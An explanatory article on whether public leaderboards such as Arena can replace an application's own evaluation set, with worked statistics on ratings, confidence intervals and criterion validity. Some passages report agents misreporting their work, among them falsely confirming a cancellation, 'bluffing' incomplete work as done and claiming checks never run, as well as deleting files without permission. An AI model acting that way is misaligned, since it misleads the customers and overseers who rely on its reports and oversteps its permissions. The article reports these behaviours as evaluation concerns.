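# Can public leaderboards such as LM Arena replace task-specific evaluation sets when deploying language-model applications?

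## What public leaderboards report and what a product team has to decide

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Companies usually build an application around the model before offering it to customers, adding written instructions, connections to databases and other software, and ordinary code that calls the model and acts on its output. There are two kinds of test for whether such an application works before it goes live. One compares models on shared tasks, and anyone can read the results, mostly for free. The other checks a single application on examples of the work it does, and the team that owns the application has to build it.

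Practitioners use the word "evals" for both model benchmarks and product evals, which causes some confusion. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught the subject to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, separate the two in the hamel.dev guide *AI Evals*. A public benchmark is a fixed, shared set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare general-purpose models. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions. A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by benchmark scores, users' votes or signals from users' work sessions. A task-specific evaluation set consists of examples and pass criteria drawn from one application, and the product team uses it to test that application as a whole.

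### An agent that cancels orders

Husain and Shankar illustrate the difference with an agent that cancels customers' orders. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by operating other software.) Suppose a customer asks an online shop to cancel the jacket she ordered last week. The application looks up her recent orders and sends them to the model, along with her message and standing instructions about the shop's cancellation policy. The model picks an order and issues a tool call, a structured request that the shop's software carries out. The software reports that the cancellation went through, or that it failed because the parcel had already left the warehouse. Then the model writes the customer a reply.

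A customer may have ordered two jackets, and the agent may cancel the wrong one. It may also tell her that the order is cancelled when the software has returned an error or has not yet returned anything. A product test therefore checks whether the agent selected the correct order and waited for the tool to succeed before confirming the cancellation. A high score on GPQA Diamond gives a team little information on either point because, as the hamel.dev guide explains, the benchmark has no access to the shop's systems. A benchmark designer could build an imaginary shop with its own orders and cancellation tool. A model's score there would be more relevant, but it would still measure performance with the imaginary shop's tool and policy.

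A model's harness is the prompts, tools, retrieval and code it runs through. Retrieval fetches documents or records for the model to read. If a team changes either the model or the harness, the application's behaviour may change, even if the other stays the same.

To find out what an agent did, a team reads its traces. A trace is the full record of one interaction: messages, retrieved documents, tool calls and final response. Error analysis means reading traces, noting what went wrong, grouping the notes into failure modes and counting how often each occurs. A failure mode is a named, recurring type of error, such as "announces the cancellation before the tool confirms it". Ordinary code can test for that one because the trace shows which event came first. Judging whether the agent clearly explained why a cancellation was refused requires human reviewers or an LLM judge, which is a language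 model prompted to decide whether an output meets a criterion.

Some failures in a trace have nothing to do with the model, so a team could never find them from a ranking of models. Husain and Shankar give the example of a support agent that reports an order as shipped but provides no tracking link, because nobody has built that feature. They advise teams to record such problems anyway.

### The main public rankings

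The best-known leaderboard is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena or LM Arena. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, reads the answers of two unnamed models, votes for the better one and then learns which models they were. Only votes cast while the models are still anonymous count, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and a statistical model turns them into ratings. The voters are whoever visits the site, including enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. They bring their own prompts and judge by their own standards, which is the method's appeal but also limits how useful the ratings are to the shop. A visitor who compares two replies that both confirm a cancellation has no order with the shop and cannot find out which reply is true.

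Arena began in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, within LMSYS, a research collective that also produced the chatbot Vicuna. The first leaderboard appeared in May of that year. In September 2024 the project moved to its own site to gain more independence, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). It became a company in spring 2025 and took its present name on 28 January 2026, dropping the "LM" because the company thought it had outgrown it.

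Published counts of Arena's votes differ by a factor of eight. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put the number at more than 10 million. On the same day in June, *$100M in eight months*, by Arena's co-founder and chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and over 10 million monthly visitors. The vote counts differ mostly because they cover different things. Arena runs separate rankings for text, web search, images, video and more, and the 82 million is a total for the platform. Image editing alone had 32,025,912 votes by 16 November (Arena, 2026). The text ranking, which is the one people usually mean when they cite Arena, had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models by 22 November (Arena, 2026). Each vote involves two models, so the average is about 43,000 votes per model. Constantin's 10 million may be the text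 count, which is close to it, or the number of monthly visitors, which matches it. For a team choosing a model for written conversation, the relevant number is the 9.2 million.

Since 4 June 2026 Arena has also ranked agents. Users give a model real work to do with tools, and Arena ranks it on signals such as retries, file downloads and the user's disapproval (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). On 8 October Arena added an Alignment Index, which includes unauthorized actions and "deceptive completion". The latter sounds very close to announcing a cancellation that never happened, so the index is more relevant to the shop than any benchmark of science questions. But it is based on the sessions of Arena's users, who ran 160,480 agent tasks in one week. Customer service was not among the six largest categories, which made up about two thirds of those tasks: code writing, research, planning, image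 and video work, document creation and debugging.

*AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks 644 models by an Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmark evaluations, and compares speed and cost separately. The evaluations in the index change between versions. In September 2026, version 4.3 came out three days after version 4.2 and replaced a banking test with one on automation. A team comparing this month's index score with last month's therefore has to check the version number first.

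One of the ten components is Terminal-Bench, which is also used as a benchmark on its own. It ranks agents by how well they do complex work in a command-line environment, where users operate a computer by typing commands. Model providers often quote scores of this kind when they release a new model.

These rankings can disagree on which model is best, even when one company publishes them. The table compares Arena's text ranking with its *Coding Index* (2026), which draws on 1,064,228 coding sessions. Both rankings date from 22 November 2026, and the table shows the only five models in the top fifteen of both. The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons.

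| Model | Place in text | Place in coding | Median cost of a coding task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 7 | $2.17 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 3 | 4 (preliminary) | $4.55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5 | 5 | $4.71 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8 | 1 | $33.11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 9 | 10 | $16.98 |

The usual measure of agreement between two such lists is a rank correlation, most commonly Spearman's rho, which ranges from -1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). It equals 1 - 6Σd² / (n(n² - 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks in the two lists. Among these five models, Gemini 4 Carbon falls from first place to fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 rises from fourth to first, while the other three stay where they are. So Σd² is 9 + 9 = 18, and rho is 1 - 108/120 = 0.1, which indicates almost no agreement.

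That figure covers only five models, all near the top of both lists, so there is little difference between them. The two rankings would almost certainly agree much better over several hundred models going back to the chatbots of 2023, since nearly any test puts a current model above one that is three years old. Rank correlations depend heavily on which models one includes, and a high correlation over hundreds of models would understate how hard it is for a team to choose among the best five. The two lists can also differ at the top in ways that matter a lot commercially. No OpenAI model is in the top fifteen for text, but six of the top fifteen entries for coding are OpenAI's.

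Each leaderboard row also ranks only one configuration of a model. Claude Opus 5.5 appears twice near the top of the coding ranking, second at the Max setting ($8.60 a task) and fifth at High ($4.71 a task). On another of its coding leaderboards, Arena has listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both by itself and as run through Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, but no leaderboard includes the shop's harness.

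### Five decisions

The team behind the cancellation agent might want evidence for five decisions:

- which models to try
- which of them to adopt
- whether a change to the prompt or the code helped
- whether the product is good enough to release
- whether it has got worse since the release

Public rankings are most useful for choosing which models to try. No small team will test 427 models, let alone 644, and most of them are out of date. Husain and Shankar concede that benchmark scores can help a team pick a promising model to start with.

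Choosing which model to adopt is harder, because the team may have four candidates within a few rating points of each other. It wants to know which one picks the right order most often, how long the customer has to wait and how much each cancellation costs. Arena and Artificial Analysis both publish costs, but for their own tasks. On Arena, the median task with Claude Fable 5.2 cost 24 cents in the text ranking and $33.11 in the coding ranking, where it also took about an hour. The same model's cost to the shop would depend on the length of the shop's instructions and how many lookups the agent makes.

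Then an engineer adds a line to the prompt that tells the agent to wait for the tool's confirmation. A public leaderboard can't show whether this helped, because it has one rating for a given model at a given setting, and that rating is the same before and after the change. More and better votes would not alter that. The gap is serious because changes like this are a large part of the daily work on an application. The hamel.dev guide warns that many developers fixate on the choice of model, and recommends that they first ask whether error analysis points to the model as the problem.

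Rankings show how models compare with one another, but to release an application, the team needs to know whether its model performs well enough. The top model of 427 may still cancel the wrong jacket order too often for the shop to accept, while the fortieth may be good enough and much cheaper. The shop has to decide how often is too often. Husain and Shankar suggest that a team report the checks that should block a release separately from the failures it can tolerate. Cancelling the wrong order would presumably block a release, while a clumsy sentence in the reply would not.

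After release, conditions unrelated to the model change. The shop rewrites its returns policy, the warehouse software starts to respond slowly, and December brings customers who write differently. The guide recommends two safeguards. Running a small, purpose-built set of examples before each new version goes out catches the return of known failures, and checking a sample of live traces finds new ones and estimates how common they are. A public ranking might eventually reflect a provider's changes to a model, but it would not reflect a slow warehouse system.

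### A strong claim and a weak one

The stronger of two claims made for leaderboards is that they can settle these decisions, so a product team needs no evaluation set of its own. Hardly anybody explicitly defends this claim for all five decisions, and for prompt changes it fails on logic alone. But the leaderboard companies' own descriptions lean towards it. Artificial Analysis invites readers to "choose the best model and provider for your use case", and Arena describes its users' sessions as evidence of real-world utility that static benchmarks alone cannot capture. Yet Artificial Analysis also offers a tool for building custom benchmarks, and Arena sells evaluations to businesses, so neither company seems to consider its general ranking sufficient.

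The weak claim is that a leaderboard can shorten the list of candidates. This requires only that the model that would serve the shop best is among those the team goes on to test, even if the leaderboard doesn't rank the models in the right order for the shop's purposes.

For choosing a model, the strong claim depends on criterion validity, the degree to which a test score predicts the outside result one cares about. For the shop, that result is the share of cancellations the agent handles correctly. A leaderboard can be precise, honest and based on millions of votes and still predict that share badly if general conversation and order handling require different abilities. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, can also make the prediction worse, because a model that has seen the questions may score better than it performs for the shop.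 Audits of Arena, comparisons between rankings, field studies and the experience of product teams are all relevant, but each has to be checked against both claims, because evidence against the strong claim may be compatible with the weak one.

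## How Arena turns votes and work sessions into a ranking

For most of its rankings, Arena asks people to choose between two anonymous answers and fits a statistical model to their votes. To rank agents, it gives each user one randomly chosen model and records how the work goes. Both methods now produce scores in the low thousands, but a 100-point gap means something different in each.

### From votes to ratings

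In the text arena, two anonymous answers appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". Visitors can continue the conversation with both models before they vote for A, vote for B, declare a tie or mark both answers as bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Anyone can say which of two answers they prefer, but *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that it is hard to get a crowd of strangers to apply one marking scheme, so the platform asks for comparisons.

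Arena discards some votes before it computes the ranking. Since July 2025, it has limited how often the most repeated prompts can count, which removes around 10% of votes. It also removes votes from conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its name (fewer than 4% of votes). In September 2025, it added a filter for people whose votes look arbitrary.

The remaining votes go into the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives each competitor a single number, its rating. If d is A's rating minus B's, the probability that a voter prefers A is

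P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that the scale comes from chess ratings and that a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. With a 20-point lead, the higher-rated model should win only about 53% of votes, since 1/(1 + 10^(-20/400)) is 0.529.

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes for the leader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
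| 30 | 54% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 400 | 91% |

A person who compared two models 20 points apart on 100 prompts would therefore prefer the lower-rated one about 47 times.

Arena's ratings are the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A beats model B in 64% of their votes, and B beats model C in 64% of theirs. The ratings would put A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. They would then predict that A beats C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. Such predictions matter because 427 models make 90,951 possible pairs. Arena's 9.2 million text votes average only about 100 per pair, and voters never compared many pairs because Arena had retired one model before adding the other.

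A single rating per language model can't show that a model is better at contracts and worse at jokes, or represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical model behind the ratings may not describe votes exactly, so they estimate uncertainty with sandwich standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even when it doesn't. The rating is then the best one-number summary of the votes, but it may still be a poor guide to any particular kind of prompt.

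The fit also uses only the differences between models' ratings. Adding 50 points to every rating would change no prediction, so the level of the scale is a convention. A "both are bad" vote can't lower both models' ratings, although it would be the most important of the four possible votes for the shop with the cancellation agent.

### How certain a rank is

Arena reports a 95% confidence interval around each rating to account for random variation in the votes it receives. The interval's width depends mainly on the number of votes. For a model with n votes against opponents of similar strength, the interval is roughly ±680/√n points. (Each such vote carries 1/4 of a unit of information about the log-odds, so the standard error is 2/√n. One unit of log-odds is 174 points, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way.) Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes,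 when the interval is about ±22 points. At 43,000 votes, the current average in the text ranking, it is about ±3 points. The true intervals are somewhat wider because the opponents' ratings are also uncertain.

More votes narrow the confidence interval but don't increase the gap between two models' scores. Even with enough votes to establish a 20-point difference, voters will still split 53 to 47 in favor of the higher-rated model.

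Since November 2025 Arena has shown a "rank spread" beside each rank, giving the model's best and worst possible ranks. The best is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. For example, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source release of the ranking code, includes sample output based on a set of votes that Arena published in July 2025. Grok 4 is third in that sample, with a rating of 1,093 and an interval from 1,078 to 1,108. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval lies entirely above Grok 4's, so Grok 4 could be second. Seven of the other nine models have intervals that reach above 1,078, so it could also be eighth.

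The calculation treats each vote as independent evidence. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* points out that the data Arena releases doesn't identify voters and that one person may have voted many times. If a small group casts a large share of the votes, the published confidence intervals are too narrow.

Models also appear in unequal numbers of battles. Arena's policy is to sample public models roughly equally, with extra battles for new and leading ones, and some battles include unreleased models that providers are testing privately. To keep frequent pairs from dominating the fit, Arena divides the weight of each vote by how often its pair appears. If one pair meets ten times as often as another, each of its votes counts a tenth as much. The ratings then approximate a tournament in which every pair meets equally often. This weighting widens the intervals around the ratings, as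 Arena acknowledged when it improved the scheme on 23 July 2025.

Reweighting can't supply information about a model that few people have voted on. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study that fitted several rating systems to part of two sets of votes and checked them against win rates in the rest. Bradley-Terry was accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. Glicko, a system from competitive video gaming, gave the most consistent results, especially when the spread was uneven. A team should therefore trust the rating of a model added last week less than the rating of a model with a year of votes, even before looking at the confidence intervals.

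### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters like long, neatly formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, asked how much of a model's rating comes from this preference. They added four features to the fit: the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. For each feature they took the difference between the two answers and divided it by the sum. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. The fitted equation becomes

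log-odds(A beats B) = (β_A - β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

where the βs are the models' strengths, the zs are the four differences, after a further rescaling, and the γs are the effects of style. A rating from this equation estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. Arena calls the adjustment style control.

Length had by far the largest effect of the four. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. LMSYS (2024) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on the harder prompts. These models are long out of date, but the result shows that presentation alone could change the order of the top models.

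Li and colleagues caution that the adjustment has limits because they only observed votes and did not vary the length of answers in an experiment. An answer that explains its reasoning is often both longer and more correct, so adjusting for length may remove credit that the model earned. The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025 Arena found that it differed between web search and ordinary chat, and went back to the unadjusted fit for the search ranking while it studied the difference. The shop's customers may well have different preferences from both groups, since someone who wants to know whether her order is cancelled probably doesn't want headings.

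Arena has since used the same technique on other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two random models, and in May it began counting the votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when the earlier part of the chat came from a model by the same company. Arena added a term for each bias to the equation. Voters' inability to check facts is harder to correct this way. In July 2026 Arena introduced a separate adjustment that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as preference.

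### Rankings for narrower kinds of prompt

A team that builds a legal assistant cares little about which model writes the best limericks. Arena's simplest remedy is to sort prompts into categories and compute a ranking from the votes in each. Its "Hard" category takes in about a third of all prompts, while "Expert", which it added on 5 November 2025, has only the most demanding 5.5%. On the same day it introduced eight occupational rankings:

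- software and IT services
- writing, literature and language
- life, physical and social science
- entertainment, sports and media
- business, management and financial operations
- mathematics
- legal and government
- medicine and healthcare

The shop would have to make do with business, which covers a great deal besides cancelled orders.

Narrower categories have fewer votes. If Expert prompts still account for 5.5% of the text total, each model has about 2,400 Expert votes on average and an interval of about ±14 points. That interval is wider than many of the gaps between models that a team would want to detect. Arena can also put prompts in the wrong category. In October 2025, it removed prompts from its coding category that merely looked like code.

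The occupational categories describe the prompt, not the person who wrote it. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, studied more than 100,000 battles and 580,000 prompts on Showdown, a rival platform run by the data company Scale. They found that users' professions, as well as their topics, shaped what they asked and which models they preferred. Legal professionals, for instance, mostly wanted help with drafting. A ranking for legal prompts that mixes lawyers with tenants and law students could therefore mislead a firm that sells only to lawyers.

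*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond categories and predicts a separate ranking for every prompt. It gives the example of someone who needs a model for SQL, the language for querying databases. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts concerned SQL, so the general ranking hardly reflects it. A ranking from the SQL votes alone would be very noisy, because at today's vote total it would have only about 260 votes per model and intervals of around ±42 points.

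Frick and colleagues instead trained a language model to read a prompt and produce a full list of Bradley-Terry ratings, one for each model on the leaderboard. The formula is the same as before, except that the ratings now depend on the prompt z:

log-odds(A beats B on z) = θ_A(z) - θ_B(z)

During training, the system takes the prompt from a real battle, produces its ratings and computes the probability of the vote the user cast. It then adjusts itself to make such votes more probable, and repeats this over 1.5 million votes. Because it learns from all of them, votes on questions about spreadsheets or Python can inform its ratings for SQL. A team can also combine the predictions for a set of its own prompts into one ranking.

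The predictions matched human votes better than the single averaged leaderboard did, and they improved as the researchers used larger models and more data. Frick and colleagues also built a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model with the best predicted rating. In January 2025 it took first place on Arena by 25 points. That lead corresponds to winning about 54% of votes against the runner-up, so choosing a model for each prompt brought a modest gain over the best single model. Arena has since released its own router, Max, and said in February 2026 that Max drew on more than five million votes.

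A product team could fit this ranking to its own work more closely than any of Arena's other chat rankings. The shop could feed in a thousand customers' messages and see which models the system ranks highest. But the system was trained only on the preferences of Arena's visitors, so it couldn't learn from their 1.5 million votes which models pick the right jacket. The router's success was also on Arena, with the same public that had supplied the training votes.

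### Ranking agents by what happens in a session

Side-by-side voting works badly for long jobs because few people would supervise two agents through the same two-hour task to vote on them. The agent ranking of June 2026 therefore works more like a medical trial. Arena randomly assigns each user's session to one model, which acts as the orchestrator: it plans the work and decides which tools to call. The user doesn't learn which model it is, and Arena extracts measurements from the session's trace.

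Random assignment is the great strength of this design. If users chose their own models, the best one might attract the hardest tasks and seem worse than it is. With assignment by lot, every model gets a similar mix of users and tasks, and a difference in results that is larger than chance must come from the model. For each measurement, the model's effect is

effect of m = mean outcome with m - mean outcome with the baseline mix

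The baseline mix normally gives every model in the ranking an equal share. Suppose users confirm success in 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks with three models. The baseline is 60%, so the effects are +10, 0 and -10 percentage points. If a fourth model joins with 80%, the baseline rises to 65% and the first three models now score +5, -5 and -15, even though they perform as well as before. Arena warns users about this. It also gives recent sessions more weight, so a score can change for either reason while the model's behaviour stays the same.

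Arena assigns models at random, but if a response seems likely to fail and break the session, Arena may switch to another model so that the user can continue. The session is then no longer clean evidence about the first model.

The ranking combined five signals at launch. Arena then redefined two of them, and the Agent Arena Index, introduced in the 18 November 2026 update, uses four. Bash, which appears in the table, is a program that runs typed commands.

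| Signal at launch | What Arena measured | In the current index |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove" | Yes, as Task Completion |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether explicit praise in the user's messages outnumbered explicit complaints | Yes |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it | Yes, but it now covers every turn that Arena can judge, so needing no correction counts in the model's favour |
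| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needed to recover from its own error | Yes, as Bash Reliability, which counts errors per command |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist | No |

The two redefinitions corrected faults in the scores. Under the old steerability score, a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit by fixing them, while one that got things right the first time earned nothing. The old bash score also ignored sessions without errors. Arena changed the steerability score on 30 September and the bash score on 12 October, when it also introduced an LLM judge to decide which commands had failed. Many models' scores shifted. Arena already had plenty of real sessions, but more examples don't correct a badly defined measure, and a team that builds its own evaluation set faces the same problem.

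The index averages the four signals equally. This is an odd weighting for the shop, whose agent never uses a command line. The weights also affect which model ranks first. In the coding version of the index on 22 November, Arena put Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of the next model. On Task Completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1,346 and Fable 5.2 had 1,338. The median coding task cost $8.38 with Sonnet 5.5, about a quarter of the cost with Fable 5.2, so a team that cares only about finished tasks might reasonably choose Sonnet 5.5.

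These index points also differ from chat points. In October Arena still reported agent scores as percentages of "net improvement", from +20.35% for Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) down to -4.80% for GPT-6 Luna (Low). The new scale resembles the chat scale, but no one votes between two agents, so the table of win probabilities doesn't apply and a lead of 107 points doesn't mean a 65% chance of winning.

Task Completion records whether the user believed the job was done, which is a serious weakness for the shop. If an agent falsely confirms a cancellation and the customer believes it, she presses "approve". Users who press neither button leave no result, so a model that drives annoyed users away before they click could look better than it is. Arena found in its own traces that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls bluffing. Its separate Alignment Index counts these cases,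 along with statements that the agent wrongly attributes to the user. In the 90,000 sessions behind the index's first edition, even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had never performed.

### Whose preferences, tasks and software

The agent results come from the work that people bring to Arena. In the week that Arena described at the launch, the tasks divided as follows:

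| Type of task | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Code writing | 17.5% |
| Research and lookup | 10.8% |
| Planning and brainstorming | 10.6% |
| Image and video work | 10.2% |
| Document creation | 9.1% |
| Code debugging | 8.9% |

About 41% of sessions ran bash commands and 27% searched the web. Sessions averaged around 16 tool calls, many more than it takes to look up and cancel an order. In August, Arena concluded that a single ranking on performance alone was no longer enough for agents, and added categories and costs. It now has separate indexes for coding, knowledge work and chat. The chat index is probably the closest to customer service, but its users are still people trying out an agent on Arena's site.

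The best published description of the people behind the chat ratings dates from January 2024, when Chiang and colleagues counted about 90,000 users. Of their conversations, 77% were in English, and the average one had 1.3 turns, so most people asked only one question before voting. The battles that Arena now draws from ordinary chats come with the earlier conversation and include longer and harder prompts, so the data is somewhat closer to how people use a real assistant.

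The software around the model belongs to Arena or to the model's provider. In the chat arena, the provider may choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The shop would use its own instead. In the agent ranking, Arena supplies the tools and varies only the orchestrator, although its method could in principle also assign harnesses at random and measure their effects. In a separate coding test in September 2026, Arena ran 21 combinations of models with three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi) and found that the choice of harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar.

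## Theory: when a general ranking carries over to one application

Nobody on Arena cancels the shop's orders, so Arena's ranking can predict the shop's results only if the qualities its users reward also help a model cancel the right jacket. Many of those qualities probably do help. To handle a cancellation, the model has to read a hurried message, match it to a list of orders, follow a page of instructions and fill in a tool call. Arena users also value careful reading and instruction-following, and providers tend to improve these skills together when they train larger models on more data. If one general ability accounts for most of the differences between models, any broad test will rank them roughly correctly for any use, and the shop would gain little from testing them itself.

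The argument against transfer is that a broad test averages over many kinds of work, so two models with the same average can differ greatly on the one kind an application needs.

### One ability behind many tests

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the social-science term "construct" for a quantity, such as mathematical reasoning, that researchers cannot measure directly and must infer from several tests. Scores from tests of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with scores from tests of other constructs (discriminant validity).

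The simplest mathematical model of this is the latent factor model. With a single factor, model m's score on test j, in standard deviations from the average, is

x_jm = λ_j g_m + e_jm

Here g_m is the model's general ability, λ_j is the test's "loading" (how strongly its scores depend on that ability), and e_jm is everything peculiar to the test, including luck. If the e_jm terms are unrelated from one test to another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose a public ranking has a loading of 0.95. If the shop's task has a loading of 0.90, the two correlate at 0.86 and the ranking is a good guide, but with a task loading of 0.35 the correlation is only 0.33.

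The shop's loading therefore limits how closely a measure of general ability can correlate with the shop's results. At a loading of 0.6, even a perfect measure would correlate at only 0.6. Collecting more votes can bring Arena's ranking closer to a perfect measure, but it won't raise that limit. The shop also can't look up its loading. To estimate it, the team would have to test a range of models on cancellations, which is the work it hoped to avoid.

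An application is most likely to have a low loading when it depends on something other than the ability to solve hard problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, concluded that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's impression, but the distinction would matter for an application that cancels orders, where the task is easy and nearly all the difficulty is in working out what the customer meant.

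### How an average can reverse

Suppose the shop also wants a program that extracts order numbers and reasons for return from customers' emails. The shop is considering two models, and a public benchmark has scored both on coding, writing and extraction. The benchmark's overall score gives these tasks weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The shop's program would spend 5% of its work on coding, 5% on writing and 90% on extraction.

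| | Coding | Writing | Extraction | Public mix | Shop's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.810 | 0.625 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.795 | 0.843 |

Model A leads the public ranking by 1.5 points, and model B is better for the shop by almost 22. Every score in the table can be accurate, because the reversal comes entirely from the weights. Model A's lead is

0.10 × coding weight + 0.05 × writing weight - 0.25 × extraction weight

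If coding and writing stay in a 5 to 3 ratio, model B takes the lead once extraction exceeds about 24.5% of the mix. The benchmark's designers chose 20%. If they had chosen 25%, model B would have ranked first on the public benchmark too, so the published order depends on a decision they could reasonably have made differently.

If one model is at least as good as another on every task, its overall score will be at least as high however the tasks are weighted. This is why a general ranking is usually reliable when it places a current model above one from 2023. It is much less reliable for comparing two current models from different companies, because one may be stronger at code and the other at careful reading.

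In psychological testing, a test has content validity if its content represents all the important aspects of what it should measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to language-model benchmarks and distinguishes it from face validity, which means only that a test looks right. The public mix in the example might have good content validity for office work in general but very poor content validity for reading emails. A benchmark with "customer service" in its name has more face validity for the shop than one with science questions, but the shop would still have to check which tasks it contains. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) argues more broadly that no benchmark can stand for ability in general, because every benchmark is a finite set of tasks chosen in a particular context.

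Averages also combine different qualities of the same answer. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, point out that several agents can all reach a pass rate of 0.75 even if one is expensive, another is slow and a third makes fragile tool calls. Their examples come from agents that help maintain industrial equipment. In one study, switching on extended reasoning in the planning model raised clarity scores from 61% to 92% but did not improve data retrieval, and total response time rose by 21.5%. In another, which used only ten scenarios, an agent that searched its documents once reached 50-68% accuracy in 9 to 20 seconds, while one that searched in several steps reached about 90% in roughly two minutes. A two-minute wait for a better answer might be acceptable to a maintenance engineer but probably not to a customer in a chat window.

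### The chance of picking the better of two models

These examples show that a ranking can fail to transfer, but the shop also needs to know how often it will. This is a question of criterion validity, which Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, distinguish from the internal quality of a dataset. Researchers often repair a benchmark by removing questions that are ambiguous or that a model can answer by a shortcut. This improves the dataset, but the same models may keep the same advantages, and then the repaired benchmark predicts performance elsewhere no better than the original. Gevers and Daelemans also ask whether a specialised benchmark adds any information beyond a measure of general ability. For the shop, Arena's business category is likewise worth consulting only if it improves on the overall ranking.

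Criterion validity is usually reported as a correlation, r, between public scores and results on the application. A correlation of 0.69 is hard to interpret when choosing between two models, but it can be converted into the probability that the model with the higher public score is also better on the application. The conversion assumes that the two sets of scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. For two models picked at random, let X be the difference between their public scores and Y the difference between their results on the application, each in standard deviations. The public ranking is correct whenever X and Y have the same sign.

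X and Y also correlate at r, so Y equals rX + √(1 - r²)Z, where Z is an independent normal variable. Plotted on a plane, the point (X, Z) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The directions in which X and Y have opposite signs take up a share arccos(r)/π of the circle. The rest of the circle gives the chance that the higher-ranked model is also better on the application:

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

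The table applies the formula to three correlations that Patel and colleagues report for agent tests.

| Correlation | What it compares | Chance that the higher-ranked model is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | The two least similar of six agent benchmarks | 60% |
| 0.69 | Public and hidden rankings in a planning contest | 74% |
| 0.85 | The two most similar of the six benchmarks | 82% |

A correlation of 0.32 is only a little better than a coin toss, which would be right 50% of the time, and even 0.85 leads to the wrong choice almost one time in five. The correlations are Spearman's, while the formula assumes Pearson's, which measures how closely scores follow a straight line, but converting them changes the percentages by less than one point. None of the three correlations involves a live product, so the shop's own could be higher or lower than all of them.

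### Why the final choice is harder than the shortlist

The formula assumes that the team picks two models at random from the whole leaderboard, but a real team picks from the top. Within that narrower group, leaderboard scores predict performance on the application less closely, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Similarly, university admission test scores predict grades less closely among admitted students, who nearly all scored well, than they would among all applicants.

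Let u be the spread of public scores on the shortlist divided by their spread on the whole leaderboard, both as standard deviations. The correlation within the shortlist is then

r' = ru / √(1 - r² + r²u²)

If the models lie around a straight line on a graph of application results against public scores, the line accounts for a share r² of the variance in application results over the whole leaderboard, and scatter around it accounts for the other 1 - r². A shortlist covers only a short piece of the line, so the explained part falls to r²u², while the scatter stays at 1 - r².

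If the spread among the shortlisted models is 0.3 times the spread of the full set of models, a correlation of 0.85 falls to 0.44, and the chance of picking the better of two models falls from 82% to about 64%. A correlation of 0.69 falls to 0.27, and the chance falls to 59%. A value of 0.3 is realistic for a short list. The top 1% of a normal distribution has about 0.31 times the full spread, and 1% of the 427 models in Arena's text ranking is about four models.

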